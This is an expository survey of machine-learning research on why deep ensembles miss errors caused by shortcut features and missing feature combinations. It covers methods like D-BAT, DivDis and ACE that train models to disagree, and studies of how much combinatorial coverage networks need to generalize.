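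If an ensemble's members converge to highly correlated solutions, the ensemble reports little uncertainty even when their shared prediction is wrong. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes this general point in a study of networks that stand in for slow engineering simulations.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this makes current estimates of epistemic uncertainty fundamentally incomplete. They split a model's expected error into three parts:

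expected error = label noise + bias + variance.

*Bias* is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over all the datasets and random starts that training might have used. *Variance* measures how far individual models scatter around that average. Part of the variance comes from which examples are in the dataset, and part from random effects in training. The members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement captures only the variance from random effects in training, not the variance due to the data or the bias.

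Jiménez and colleagues showed this on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and changes slowly on the right, where they are noisier. An ensemble smoothed over the rapid oscillations and counted the resulting errors as noise. Its estimates on the left were therefore too high for aleatoric uncertainty and too low for epistemic uncertainty. They also trained models on 20 separately drawn datasets, with ten random starts for each, and these models varied more than the members of an ordinary ensemble of ten.

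The two-feature problem lets us test the argument on the cow in the desert. The correct score is 1, and the labels have no noise. With standard normal starting weights, the average score across members is (*a*² − *b*²)/(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the animal and background cues. The squared bias is the squared distance from this average to 1, which is 4*b*⁴/(*a*² + *b*²)². The variance is the one calculated earlier. With *b* = 1, this gives:

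| Strength of animal cue, *a* | Squared bias | Variance | Share of expected squared error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 3.37 | 0.33 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 3.92 | 0.04 | 1% |

When the animal cue is faint, disagreement within the ensemble accounts for only 1 percent of the expected squared error. The argument therefore holds for the cow in the desert, and it is strongest where the ensemble is most confidently wrong.

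Retraining on new datasets from the same source would not help, because each would give the model the same equation. The variance due to the data is therefore zero here. *Bootstrapping*, which trains each member on a random resample of the original collection, cannot help either, because a resample contains only photographs already in the collection. Jiménez and colleagues note this limitation in general terms.

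*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a partial defence of ordinary ensembles. In its experiments on various deep-learning tasks, random effects in training caused more of the variation between models than the choice of data did, so ensembles captured most of it. They also do so for the cow in the desert, where random starts cause all the variation. But the defence concerns variance, and the main problem in the last two rows of the table is bias.

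Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge. If the training data lacks a combination, held-out photographs from the same source lack it too, so the engineer would need photographs from elsewhere or an expert who knows that cows can stand in deserts. Without either, a lower bound close to zero provides almost no information. Another option is to change the training procedure to reward disagreement, which ordinary ensembles don't do.

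### Estimates that shrink as networks grow

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten simple networks, varying the networks' width and the number of training images. In several settings, ensembles of larger networks had less epistemic uncertainty. In theory they should have more, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways. On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where theory predicts the highest values.

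The larger networks were generally more accurate, so the networks themselves were not failing. The same pattern appeared with *Monte Carlo dropout*, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. In an ensemble of ten larger convolutional networks, adding training images even increased the uncertainty until the training set reached about a thousand images.

Fellaji and Pennerath also tested whether epistemic uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. It did worse than chance for large networks trained on few images and for small networks trained on many. It worked well for large networks with plenty of data, which is the more common situation in practice.

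In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) reproduced the shrinking on MNIST and proposed an explanation. Suppose that, for an image of a cow in a desert, half of all trained networks assign "cow" a probability of 0.99 and the other half assign it 0.01. Suppose we then put the networks into many random groups, average the predictions within each group, and measure the disagreement between groups.

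| Networks per group | Epistemic uncertainty between groups (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.21 |
| 16 | 0.04 |

Averaging pulls every group's prediction towards 0.5, so the groups agree more and more, even though the individual networks disagree as much as ever. The total uncertainty remains 1 bit, so as the epistemic term falls, the aleatoric term rises by the same amount.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network behaves like an ensemble because it averages the outputs of many internal parts. To test this, Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide digit classifier, choosing ones that differed from one another but still fitted the training data. Their disagreement nearly matched that of an ensemble of separately trained networks. Kirsch says this result is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

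Estimates of epistemic uncertainty can all fall and remain useful for ranking inputs. In Kirsch's MNIST experiments, wider networks gave lower estimates but were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. However, an engineer who keeps a fixed alarm threshold while moving to larger networks could lose most of the warnings.

But Kirsch's method can recover only disagreement that is already in the network. If all the sub-networks have learned the background rule, extracting them would not produce a warning about the cow in the desert.

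### Confident errors far from the data

Researchers knew about confident errors on unfamiliar inputs well before these debates. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) trained a network to classify gender from the faces of people aged 18 to 59, then tested it on younger and older people. The error rate was 2.8 percent on familiar ages and 14.7 percent on unfamiliar ones. Among predictions made with at least 99 percent confidence, errors were 12 times as common for the unfamiliar ages.

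An ensemble of ten networks narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar ages but did not close it. Li and Hoiem first recalibrated the networks to reduce their overconfidence on familiar faces. The ensemble's average gap on unfamiliar ages was then 7.7 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for a single uncalibrated network. The single network's gap on familiar ages was only 1.3 points. The ensemble made about as many errors on unfamiliar ages as the single network.

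The ages in this test were new factor values, since the training set contained no children or old people of either gender. To create a missing combination, Li and Hoiem would have had to train on, say, young women and old men, and test on old women. The unfamiliar breeds in their test on cats and dogs were also new factor values.

A property of common networks helps to explain such confidence. A network of ReLU units divides the input space into finitely many regions with straight edges, and within each region its scores are linear functions of the input. As one feature keeps growing, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the scores change at a constant rate, and the conversion to probabilities turns a growing difference between scores into near-certainty. For instance, if the score for "cow" exceeds the score for "camel" by 2*x* − 3, the probability of "cow"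 is 73 percent at *x* = 2, 99.3 percent at *x* = 4 and above 99.99999 percent at *x* = 10.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) prove that, under mild conditions, the common measures of uncertainty settle at a fixed level as the feature grows, for ensembles as well as single networks. Each member's prediction stops changing, so the disagreement between members does too. That disagreement may settle at a high or low value, but it no longer reflects how far the input is from the training data.

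The theorem does not apply directly to a cow in a desert, because that input is not extreme. In the two-feature problem, it lies at (*a*, −*b*), the same distance from the origin as the cow on grass at (*a*, *b*).

Methods that measure an input's distance from the training data address extreme inputs more directly. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these methods among the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation than an ensemble. Most measure distance between a network's internal features rather than raw pixels. If those features mainly encode the background, a cow in a desert will be close to the training images of camels in deserts.

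### What the standard tests measure

Ensembles earned much of their reputation in tests on corrupted images. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) used 80 pairings of corruption type and severity, and found that accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as severity increased, but that ensembles were the best calibrated under severe corruption. These tests contain no new combinations of the kind considered here, because blurring a photograph of a cow on grass leaves the cow and the grass together.

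More recent evaluations give reason to doubt that epistemic uncertainty is the right signal for unfamiliar inputs. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10 and tested it on a mixture of four parts CIFAR-10 photographs to one part pictures of house numbers. The house numbers did not have systematically higher epistemic uncertainty than the photographs. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest, epistemic uncertainty was the worst of the scores they compared, behind even aleatoric uncertainty.

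They also show that the size of an ensemble limits the epistemic uncertainty it can report. Learning which of *M* members is right provides at most log₂ *M* bits of information. For five members that is 2.32 bits, while uncertainty over ten classes can reach 3.32 bits. The limit doesn't matter for the cow in the desert, because two members can report the full bit. The more serious problem is that an ensemble, as Aldomà and colleagues put it, "quantifies disagreement among existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones". If no member has learned the animal rule, adding more members that classify by background won't reveal it.

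Aldomà and colleagues propose also estimating how likely each input is under the training distribution. A perfect estimate would flag every cow in a desert, since that combination has zero probability in training. They acknowledge that this is very difficult for images. Existing models sometimes assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

The choice of test also affects which method looks best. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods by how well they identified *regret*, the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible predictor. Regret was estimated on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 test photographs. The same methods were then ranked by how well they detected images from other datasets. The correlation between the two rankings (1 means identical, 0 means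 unrelated) was 0.18 when the other images were similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.04 when they were very different. Regret rankings from different random starts had a correlation of 0.93, so instability in the regret ranking does not explain the disagreement.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag every missing combination, whereas an estimate of regret should flag only those that the classifier gets wrong. The additive model trained on three combinations correctly labels the camel on grass, a combination absent from its training data, so its regret there is zero.

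The regret ranking agreed much better, at 0.96, with a test of how well each method chose which predictions to withhold, so this test is probably a better guide to whether a method identifies its own errors. But the regret and withholding tests both used ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so neither shows how the methods would do on missing combinations.

How often an ensemble's members disagree might also be used to estimate a classifier's error rate without labels. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-10. The estimates became less reliable as disagreement rose, and were markedly worse on images from a different source. Checking whether the method can be trusted on new data requires labels, which could instead be used to measure the error directly.

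### Testing a red 5

Few studies directly measure how ordinary ensembles respond to missing combinations. The studies above mostly use new classes, new datasets, damaged images or new values of a single factor. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) comes closer. It divides an image into parts and scores unfamiliar parts separately from familiar parts in an invalid arrangement. However, it aims to detect such images and does not measure whether an ensemble disagrees about them. A missing combination can also be a valid arrangement, such as a cow in a desert, that happens to be absent from the training data.

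The coloured digits would be a suitable test because a researcher can fill the six missing cells by recolouring existing images. The important measurement is how often the ensemble is confidently wrong in each cell, because an average over all test images could hide a cell where every member makes the same mistake. If the members rely on colour over shape as consistently as the networks of Scimeca and colleagues did, they will all group a red 5 with the digits 1–3.

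## Ensembles trained to disagree on unlabelled images

An ordinary ensemble gives no warning about a missing combination if all its members have learned the same shortcut. However, an engineer may have unlabelled photographs of cows in deserts, for instance from a camera already running in a new place. A training procedure can use these photographs to push the members towards different rules, because rules that fit the training labels equally well can give different answers on them. Without labels, the photographs don't show which rule is right.

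Researchers call a dataset *underspecified* when several rules fit it equally well. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, who use cows and camels as their own example, make this precise. They consider all the rules whose error on the training distribution is below a small threshold, and count two of them as the same if they agree on every unlabelled photograph. The four rules that fit the cow and camel photographs differ only on the missing combinations:

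| Rule | Cow in desert | Camel on grass |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | cow | camel |
| Background | camel | cow |
| Mostly cow ("camel" only for a camel in a desert) | cow | cow |
| Mostly camel ("cow" only for a cow on grass) | camel | camel |

Unlabelled pictures of both missing combinations separate all four rules. If the unlabelled set contains cows in deserts but no camels on grass, the animal rule and the mostly-cow rule give the same label to every picture in it, so the set can't separate them.

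### A second network that has to differ

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a method called D-BAT, which trains networks one after another:

1. Train a network on the labelled photographs in the ordinary way.
2. Train a second network on the same labels, but add a penalty whenever it agrees with the first network on an unlabelled photograph.
3. For a larger ensemble, repeat step 2, penalising each new network for agreeing with any earlier one.

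A setting α controls how much the penalty counts relative to errors on the labels. With 0 for "cow" and 1 for "camel", the penalty for one unlabelled photograph is

−log(*p*₁(0)·*p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1)·*p*₂(0)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two networks' probabilities and the logarithm is natural. The expression in brackets is the chance that the answers would differ if we drew one at random from each network's probabilities. Suppose the first network is 99 percent confident that a cow in a desert is a camel:

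| Second network's "camel" probability | Chance that the answers differ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0198 | 3.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.9802 | 0.02 |

If the first network follows the background, the second has to match the training labels and give the opposite answer on both missing combinations, which only the animal rule does. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for two binary features that always agree in training. The proof assumes unlabelled inputs spread evenly over the cases where the features conflict.

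The method can also fail to learn the animal rule. If the first network follows the mostly-cow rule, the second minimises the penalty by following the mostly-camel rule. Their disagreement about every cow in a desert is a correct warning, but neither network has learned to recognise the animal. D-BAT therefore works best when simplicity bias leads the first network to learn a clean shortcut.

In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this on the ordinary Waterbirds data, where the mismatched combinations are rare but present. With only bird labels, D-BAT averaged 60.2 percent accuracy on bird type, and the results varied widely between runs. When they gave one network the background labels instead, bird accuracy rose to 89.6 percent. They suggest that the network with background labels learned a cleaner rule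 for the other network to disagree with.

### Accuracy with perfect shortcuts

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three datasets in which an easy feature predicted every training label. In one, each digit had its own colour. In the other two, handwritten 0s always appeared with one kind of clothing or vehicle and 1s with another. At test time the easy feature was random, so the network had to use the digit's shape, the garment or the vehicle. The table gives accuracy in percent with unlabelled images from the test distribution and with unlabelled images of other objects.

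| Intended feature | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test | D-BAT, other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape | 12.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Coat or dress | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |

The 90.1 percent figure comes from an easier version with five digits instead of ten, where ordinary training scored 27.1 percent. In the vehicle test, the "other objects" were things such as frogs and cats, and the result was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Training the networks to disagree on these images evidently did little to teach the second one the difference between cars and trucks.

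These figures are for the better of two networks, and identifying that network requires either labels for some mismatched images or a person who knows that colour is irrelevant.

The gains varied on datasets without an artificial perfect shortcut. Accuracy in detecting cancer in tissue images from a new hospital rose from 80.3 to 93.1 percent. Accuracy in recognising household objects in a new style of picture rose only from 50.4 to 51.1 percent, which is within the noise.

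### Uncertainty after training to disagree

Pagliardini and colleagues also tested whether the disagreement gives a useful estimate of uncertainty. They trained pairs of networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, using the digits 2 to 9 as unlabelled images for D-BAT. They tested the pairs on blends of a zero and a one, including extreme blends that exaggerated one digit and subtracted the other. Ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between the two classes, but the D-BAT pairs were also uncertain about the extreme blends. Both methods were about 99 percent accurate on normal digits.

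A larger test used ensembles of four networks trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five as unlabelled images. The ensembles then classified images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave more than 90 percent confidence to one of the five classes they were trained on. D-BAT's confidence was mostly below 70 percent, and its accuracy on the familiar classes was almost the same (91.2 percent, compared with 92 for ordinary ensembles).

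D-BAT had an advantage in these tests because its networks had already been trained to disagree on unfamiliar objects. The tests also used new classes and distorted digits, so they don't directly measure uncertainty about missing combinations. Accuracy on mismatched digits and clothing is better evidence about that uncertainty, because if one network classifies by the garment and the other by the digit, they will disagree whenever the two conflict.

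### Independent heads and a few labels

Lee and colleagues' method, *DivDis*, trains a single network with several *heads*, small output layers that share the rest of the network. Every head learns to predict the training labels. On the unlabelled photographs, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer gives as little information as possible about another's.

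The reason for choosing independence over outright opposition is that a head could simply reverse another head's answer on every unlabelled photograph. It would then disagree completely while still relying on the same feature. To measure dependence, DivDis uses the mutual information between two heads' answers *y*₁ and *y*₂ over the whole unlabelled set:

Σ p(*y*₁, *y*₂) log [p(*y*₁, *y*₂) / (p(*y*₁)·p(*y*₂))].

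This is zero for independent answers and as high for a reversed copy as for an exact one. If the unlabelled set contains all four combinations of animal and background equally often, the possible pairs of rules give these values:

| Pair of rules | Photographs on which they agree | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 50% | 0 |
| Mostly cow and mostly camel | 50% | 0.12 |
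| Animal or background with either "mostly" rule | 75% | 0.31 |
| Animal rule twice | 100% | 1 |

Only the animal and background pair reaches zero. An optional penalty keeps each head's share of "cow" answers close to an expected value, so a head cannot achieve independence by giving every unlabelled photograph the same label.

To choose a head, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling either the photographs on which the heads differ most or a random sample. A person can also look at heat maps of the image regions each head relies on, and reject a head that relies on the background.

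If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the background, labelling one mismatched photograph is enough to choose between them. If half the photographs are mismatched, labelling four chosen at random gives a 94 percent chance of including at least one mismatched photograph. If only a tenth are mismatched, it takes 29 to reach 95 percent.

Lee and colleagues tested this on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA in which the training set contained only the usual combinations. With 4 labelled target photographs, DivDis had higher worst-group accuracy than two fine-tuning methods had with 128. One of these methods added the labelled photographs to the training set, and the other used them to retrain the network's last layer. DivDis needs fewer labels because it uses them only to choose between two rules it has already learned. But it had also trained on unlabelled photographs of all four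 combinations, which the fine-tuning methods did not use. The comparison therefore favours DivDis when unlabelled photographs are plentiful and labels are expensive, but it doesn't show that four labels would be enough without the unlabelled photographs.

On this version of Waterbirds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 percent with 16 labels, compared with 7.0 percent for ordinary training and 47.1 percent for GroupDRO. When Lee and colleagues used labels to pick the better member of an ordinary two-member ensemble, that member reached only 36.0 percent, presumably because both members had learned to rely mainly on the background.

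The researchers also tested DivDis on chest X-rays. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a thin drain, which doctors insert as treatment. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, which doesn't help diagnose untreated patients. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking a random patient with the condition above one without it) from 0.717 to 0.737. This gain is small, and the researchers had to know about the shortcut in advance, because they balanced the unlabelled X-rays between patients with and without drains.

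### Sensitivity to the unlabelled images

For their 2023 critique, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues varied the share of mismatched images in the unlabelled set. They used digits paired with vehicles or clothing, as Pagliardini and colleagues had done. D-BAT worked best when every unlabelled image was mismatched, and DivDis when half of them were. At other shares, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

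The cow and camel rules show why. If all the unlabelled photographs are mismatched, the animal and background rules always give opposite answers. Their mutual information is 1 bit, so DivDis penalises the desired pair as heavily as two copies of the same rule. If only half are mismatched, D-BAT penalises the animal rule for agreeing with the background rule about cows on grass, where both are right. The average D-BAT penalty is then about 1.97, compared with 0.02 when all the photographs are mismatched.

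Neither condition is likely to hold by chance. For example, a camera in a desert may photograph a hundred camels for every cow. An engineer who doesn't know the share of mismatched images can't tell which method suits the data, and estimating that share requires some idea of what the shortcut is.

The developers of the two methods do not seem to have replied directly to this critique, but Daniels and colleagues' method, *ACE*, addresses the problem by encouraging disagreement on only some of the unlabelled images. The user sets a lower bound on the share of images where its two heads should disagree, for example 10 percent. During training, ACE finds the images on which the heads are already most likely to disagree, up to that share, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those images. It does not encourage disagreement on the other images, so both heads can remain right about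 cows on grass.

Daniels and colleagues varied the share of mismatched images from 10 to 100 percent on six datasets with perfect shortcuts. They confirmed that DivDis did best when about 50 percent of the images were mismatched, and D-BAT when all of them were. With its bound set at 10 percent, ACE beat both methods when 10 percent of the images were mismatched. With the bound at 50 percent, it beat them when at least half the images were mismatched but did poorly when fewer were.

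ACE therefore accepts a wider range of unlabelled sets, but the user must still choose the bound. Daniels and colleagues propose raising it until the error on held-out data jumps, because too high a bound forces the heads to disagree where both should be right. They admit that their threshold for a jump is somewhat ad hoc, and they chose it using information about the true share and the test accuracy.

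### Which alternative rule the network learns

Even with suitable unlabelled images, fitting the labels and disagreeing elsewhere doesn't guarantee that any member is right. Benoit and colleagues prove that for *n* unlabelled images with two possible labels, there can be 2*n* − 1 rules that agree pairwise on at most half the images, while none gets more than half of them right. With one cow in a desert and one camel on grass, *n* is 2, and the three rules can be the background, mostly-cow and mostly-camel rules. Any two of these agree on at most one image, but none labels both images correctly, as the animal rule would.

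Whether a network learns the animal rule therefore depends on which rules it learns easily. Benoit and colleagues tried several network designs and *pretraining* methods, which train a network on other images first. On Waterbirds with a perfect shortcut and on a set of household objects, the best choice beat the second best by 10 to 20 points. The best choice differed between the datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which choice would be best. Adding networks to the ensemble did not close the gap. For the second-best choice on Waterbirds, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1 percent with both two and five networks.

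The best network design for D-BAT can also depend on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and changed only the unlabelled images. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2 percent accuracy and a convolutional one 56.7 percent. With another set, the fully connected network fell to 55.4 percent and the convolutional one rose to 77.0 percent. The researchers constructed these sets to reverse the ranking, so the experiment shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are in practice.

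A network can also satisfy the disagreement penalty by using an irrelevant feature. If the unlabelled photographs come from a different camera, the second network could learn the background rule for the old camera and the opposite rule for the new one. It would then fit the training labels and disagree with the first network on every unlabelled photograph without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets of images apart is easier than learning a new feature, and Daniels and colleagues report a similar limitation for ACE.

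Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, point out that training cannot directly maximise the number of differing answers, because that count changes in jumps, so methods use smooth substitutes. They prove that minimising some existing substitutes can fail to maximise the true disagreement, and they note that D-BAT's penalty has no formal guarantee of doing so. Their own substitute has this guarantee, and it produced more disagreement in almost 80 percent of the cases they tested. This helps check how far a model's answers could be wrong on new data, but it helps find the animal rule only if the added disagreement comes from the right feature.

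### Training without a separate unlabelled set

Some newer methods do not require collecting unlabelled images. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) applied D-BAT's penalty to ImageNet by making networks disagree on training images that were hard for the ensemble to classify. To save computation, the method compared one random pair of networks at a time and trained only the last two layers.

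One measure of disagreement is the number of different answers an ensemble of five networks gives to each image. On slightly corrupted photographs, D-BAT and DivDis averaged 1.04, no better than an ordinary ensemble's 1.09. The version of the new method that best detected unfamiliar classes averaged 1.36 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 4.68 on iNaturalist pictures of other classes, a difference that could usefully warn users. But in the version that best detected corrupted images, all five networks gave different answers even to ordinary photographs, so users have to rely on small differences in how strongly the networks disagree.

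This method is less suited to missing combinations, because the animal rule and the background rule give the same label for every training photograph, even the hard ones. Disagreement about a blurred cow on grass could come from any feature.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* takes a more direct approach by generating the missing combinations. It reports that diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can produce new combinations of features at certain stages of training, even when those features were correlated in all their training images. Researchers can then train an ensemble to disagree on these images, which don't need labels. The approach works only if the diffusion model produces missing combinations, such as a cow in a desert.

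### A question for a person, or a reason to abstain

When two networks trained this way disagree about a photograph, the system can ask a person to label it. The label is also evidence about which network to use for similar photographs.

*Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by a group that includes two of DivDis's authors, keeps all the heads and weights each in proportion to exp(−number of errors), so a single label need not settle the choice between them. If two heads start with equal weight, the correct one has 73 percent of the weight after one label on which they differ, and 99.3 percent after five. This protects against an occasional labelling mistake.

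They used the method mainly to adapt models that predict which chatbot answers a user will prefer. With a few examples from each user, it improved accuracy by 20 percent across 32 tasks. They found it ineffective for some other changes in the data, such as those in a set of real-world tests that includes new hospitals and camera sites. They also did not train the heads to disagree. If every head has learned the background rule, reweighting them cannot recover the animal rule.

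If nobody is available to answer, the system can abstain. When two confident networks give opposite answers about a cow in a desert, the average probability of each answer is close to 50 percent, so a system that requires more than 90 percent would abstain. Networks that agree may still share a mistake that the unlabelled photographs did not expose.

For the chest X-rays, if one head relies on the lung and the other on the drain, they will disagree about an untreated patient with a collapsed lung. A radiologist should then read the image before anyone acts on either prediction.

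## Shapes and colours: how many combinations a network must see

Asking a person about doubtful photographs deals with missing combinations one at a time. An engineer who controls the data collection could instead gather enough combinations for the network to handle the rest. An additive model can fill in a ten-by-ten table from as few as 19 well-chosen combinations, but in controlled experiments, networks that learn from images have needed far more.

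### The same number of partners for every value

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, built training sets with two settings. Each of two factors has *n* values, and each value appears in training with exactly *k* values of the other factor. The training set then contains *nk* of the *n*² combinations, the other *n*(*n* − *k*) form the test set, and coverage is *k*/*n*. With three digits, three colours and *k* = 2, the design looks like this:

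| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | seen | seen | missing |
| **3** | missing | seen | seen |
| **6** | seen | missing | seen |

Besides coloured digits, they used hearts of various sizes and orientations, simple 3D objects of various sizes and colours, computer-rendered animals against various backgrounds, and abstract outlines that they drew themselves. Other properties, such as position, varied freely. For each dataset they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch with two outputs, so that it had to name both properties, such as the digit and its colour.

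A network's accuracy on new combinations can rise and fall during training. Uselis and colleagues kept the version that did best on the test combinations themselves. An engineer can't do this, because it requires labelled images of the missing combinations. The choice favours the networks, which makes their failures more convincing and their successes less so.

With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, accuracy on the seen combinations was close to 100 percent. On the unseen ones, digit recognition fell by about 78 points to roughly 22 percent, which is worse than guessing among three digits. Colour is probably the cause. In training, a blue digit was always a 3 or a 6, so blue was evidence against 0. A network that uses this evidence will tend to reject 0 when shown a blue 0, just as a classifier trained without waterbirds on land rejects "waterbird" when the background is a forest.

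In each dataset, the networks still recognised at least one of the two factors fairly well. The drop on that factor ranged from 3 points (for the orientation of an outline) to 17 (for the colour of a 3D object). This is consistent with simplicity bias, since a network can recognise the easy factor using little information about the other one.

The network gets the missing combinations wrong, even though the training images contained enough information to fill the gaps. The six seen combinations connect all six values, so an additive model could work out a blue 0 as a green 0, minus a green 3, plus a blue 3. Under the additive assumption, no epistemic uncertainty remains about the missing combinations.

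### More images or more combinations

To test whether more data would help, Uselis and colleagues kept the combinations fixed and increased the number of images from 7,500 to 30,000 for the coloured digits and the 3D objects. They used up to 120,000 images for the hearts and the outlines. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on seen ones.

This test is weaker than it looks because it used *k* = 1. Each digit had its own colour, so the two factors were fully confounded, and more such images could not separate them. A repeat on MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects, is better evidence because it used *k* = 2, where the data determine the answer under the additive assumption. More images of the same combinations did not help there either.

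More combinations did help. The table gives accuracy in percent on unseen combinations for networks that all trained on 60,000 images:

| Dataset | Coverage | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 40% | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| Coloured digits | 80% | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Abstract outlines | 93% | 80.1 | 66.0 |

For the digits, doubling the coverage halved the number of images per combination but still raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 29 points. For the outlines, the transformer's accuracy fell from 66.0 to 57.3 percent when it was given twice as many images of the same combinations. High coverage does not guarantee success either. ResNet-50 got a fifth of the answers wrong on the outlines even when only one combination in fourteen was missing.

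When *k* stayed the same and *n* grew, accuracy on unseen combinations generally rose, even though coverage fell and the network had more wrong answers to choose from. Coverage therefore does not fully measure what a training set offers. One possible reason for the rise is that learning each pair separately becomes less efficient as the number of pairs grows. A network trained on three digits in two colours each has six pairs to learn, and one trained on ten digits in two colours each has twenty, but a rule that recognises a digit's shape is equally complex however many colours there are.

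### Three phases of learning

A network can fail on a blue 0 because its internal features don't contain the digit's shape, or because they contain it in a form that the output layer misclassifies when the colour is new. To distinguish these cases, Uselis and colleagues froze the trained network and fitted a new linear classifier, called a *probe*, to its features. They trained the probe on images of every combination, including those missing from the network's training data. If the probe can identify the digit, the features contain information about its shape.

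They found three phases as coverage increased:

| Coverage | Accuracy of the probe | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | below 80% | at chance |
| 25–75% | about 100% | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | about 100% | above 90% on most datasets |

At the lowest coverage, the network has learned shortcuts, and its features do not reliably separate the values of each factor. In the middle range, the features contain enough information to identify both factors, but the output layer has learned to use it only for combinations in the training data. Retraining the output layer could correct this, but would require images of the missing combinations.

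In the third phase, the features take on a particular structure, which the paper calls *linear factorisation*. A network represents each image as a vector, a long list of numbers. The representation is linearly factored if the vector for every combination is the sum of one vector per factor value:

vector(blue 0) = vector(blue) + vector(0).

To measure how closely a network fits this description, the researchers estimated a vector for each digit and each colour, added them up, and compared the sums with the actual vectors:

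*R*² = 1 − (squared distance from the sums) / (squared distance from the overall average),

where both distances are totalled over all images. A perfectly factored representation has *R*² = 1. Above 75 percent coverage, *R*² exceeded 0.8, and the vectors for one factor were nearly perpendicular to those for the other.

Compositional risk minimisation builds an additive form into the model. Here an ordinary network learns something similar, but only after seeing most of the combinations of shape and colour.

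### Why two combinations per value could be enough

Uselis and colleagues prove that if the representation is linearly factored, *k* = 2 is enough for a linear classifier to get every unseen combination right.

1. Average the vectors of all training images that show a given combination, such as green 0s. This removes the effect of position and other properties that vary independently of the two factors. Then subtract the average over the whole training set.
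2. Each averaged vector is now the sum of an unknown digit vector and an unknown colour vector. With *k* = 2 there are 2*n* such equations and 2*n* unknown vectors, so one can solve for the vectors.
3. Add the digit and colour vectors for any missing combination to find where its images will lie. If the digit vectors and colour vectors point in independent directions, a linear classifier can cancel the colour and read off the digit.

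The second step needs a small repair. The training combinations form a ring in which each one shares a value with the next. Alternately adding and subtracting the equations around this ring gives 0 = 0, so one equation follows from the others. The equations therefore leave a shift undetermined, since one can add any vector to all the digit vectors and subtract it from all the colour vectors without changing any sum. Elsewhere in the proof, the paper shows that the vectors for each factor average to zero, which fixes the shift.

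The arrangement of the combinations matters too. If the digits 1 and 2 appear only in red and green, and 3 and 4 only in blue and yellow, every value has two partners, as the theorem requires. But the table splits into two unconnected parts, and nothing in the data determines how to represent a blue 1. The theorem holds because the researchers' diagonal pattern links all the values in a single ring.

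The independence condition can also fail. With *n* values per factor, the vectors need to span 2*n* − 1 dimensions. Uselis and colleagues say that their networks often met this condition, but that it becomes harder to meet as *n* grows, since some factors may fit into only a few dimensions. Size could be one such factor, because a network could represent all sizes along a single line.

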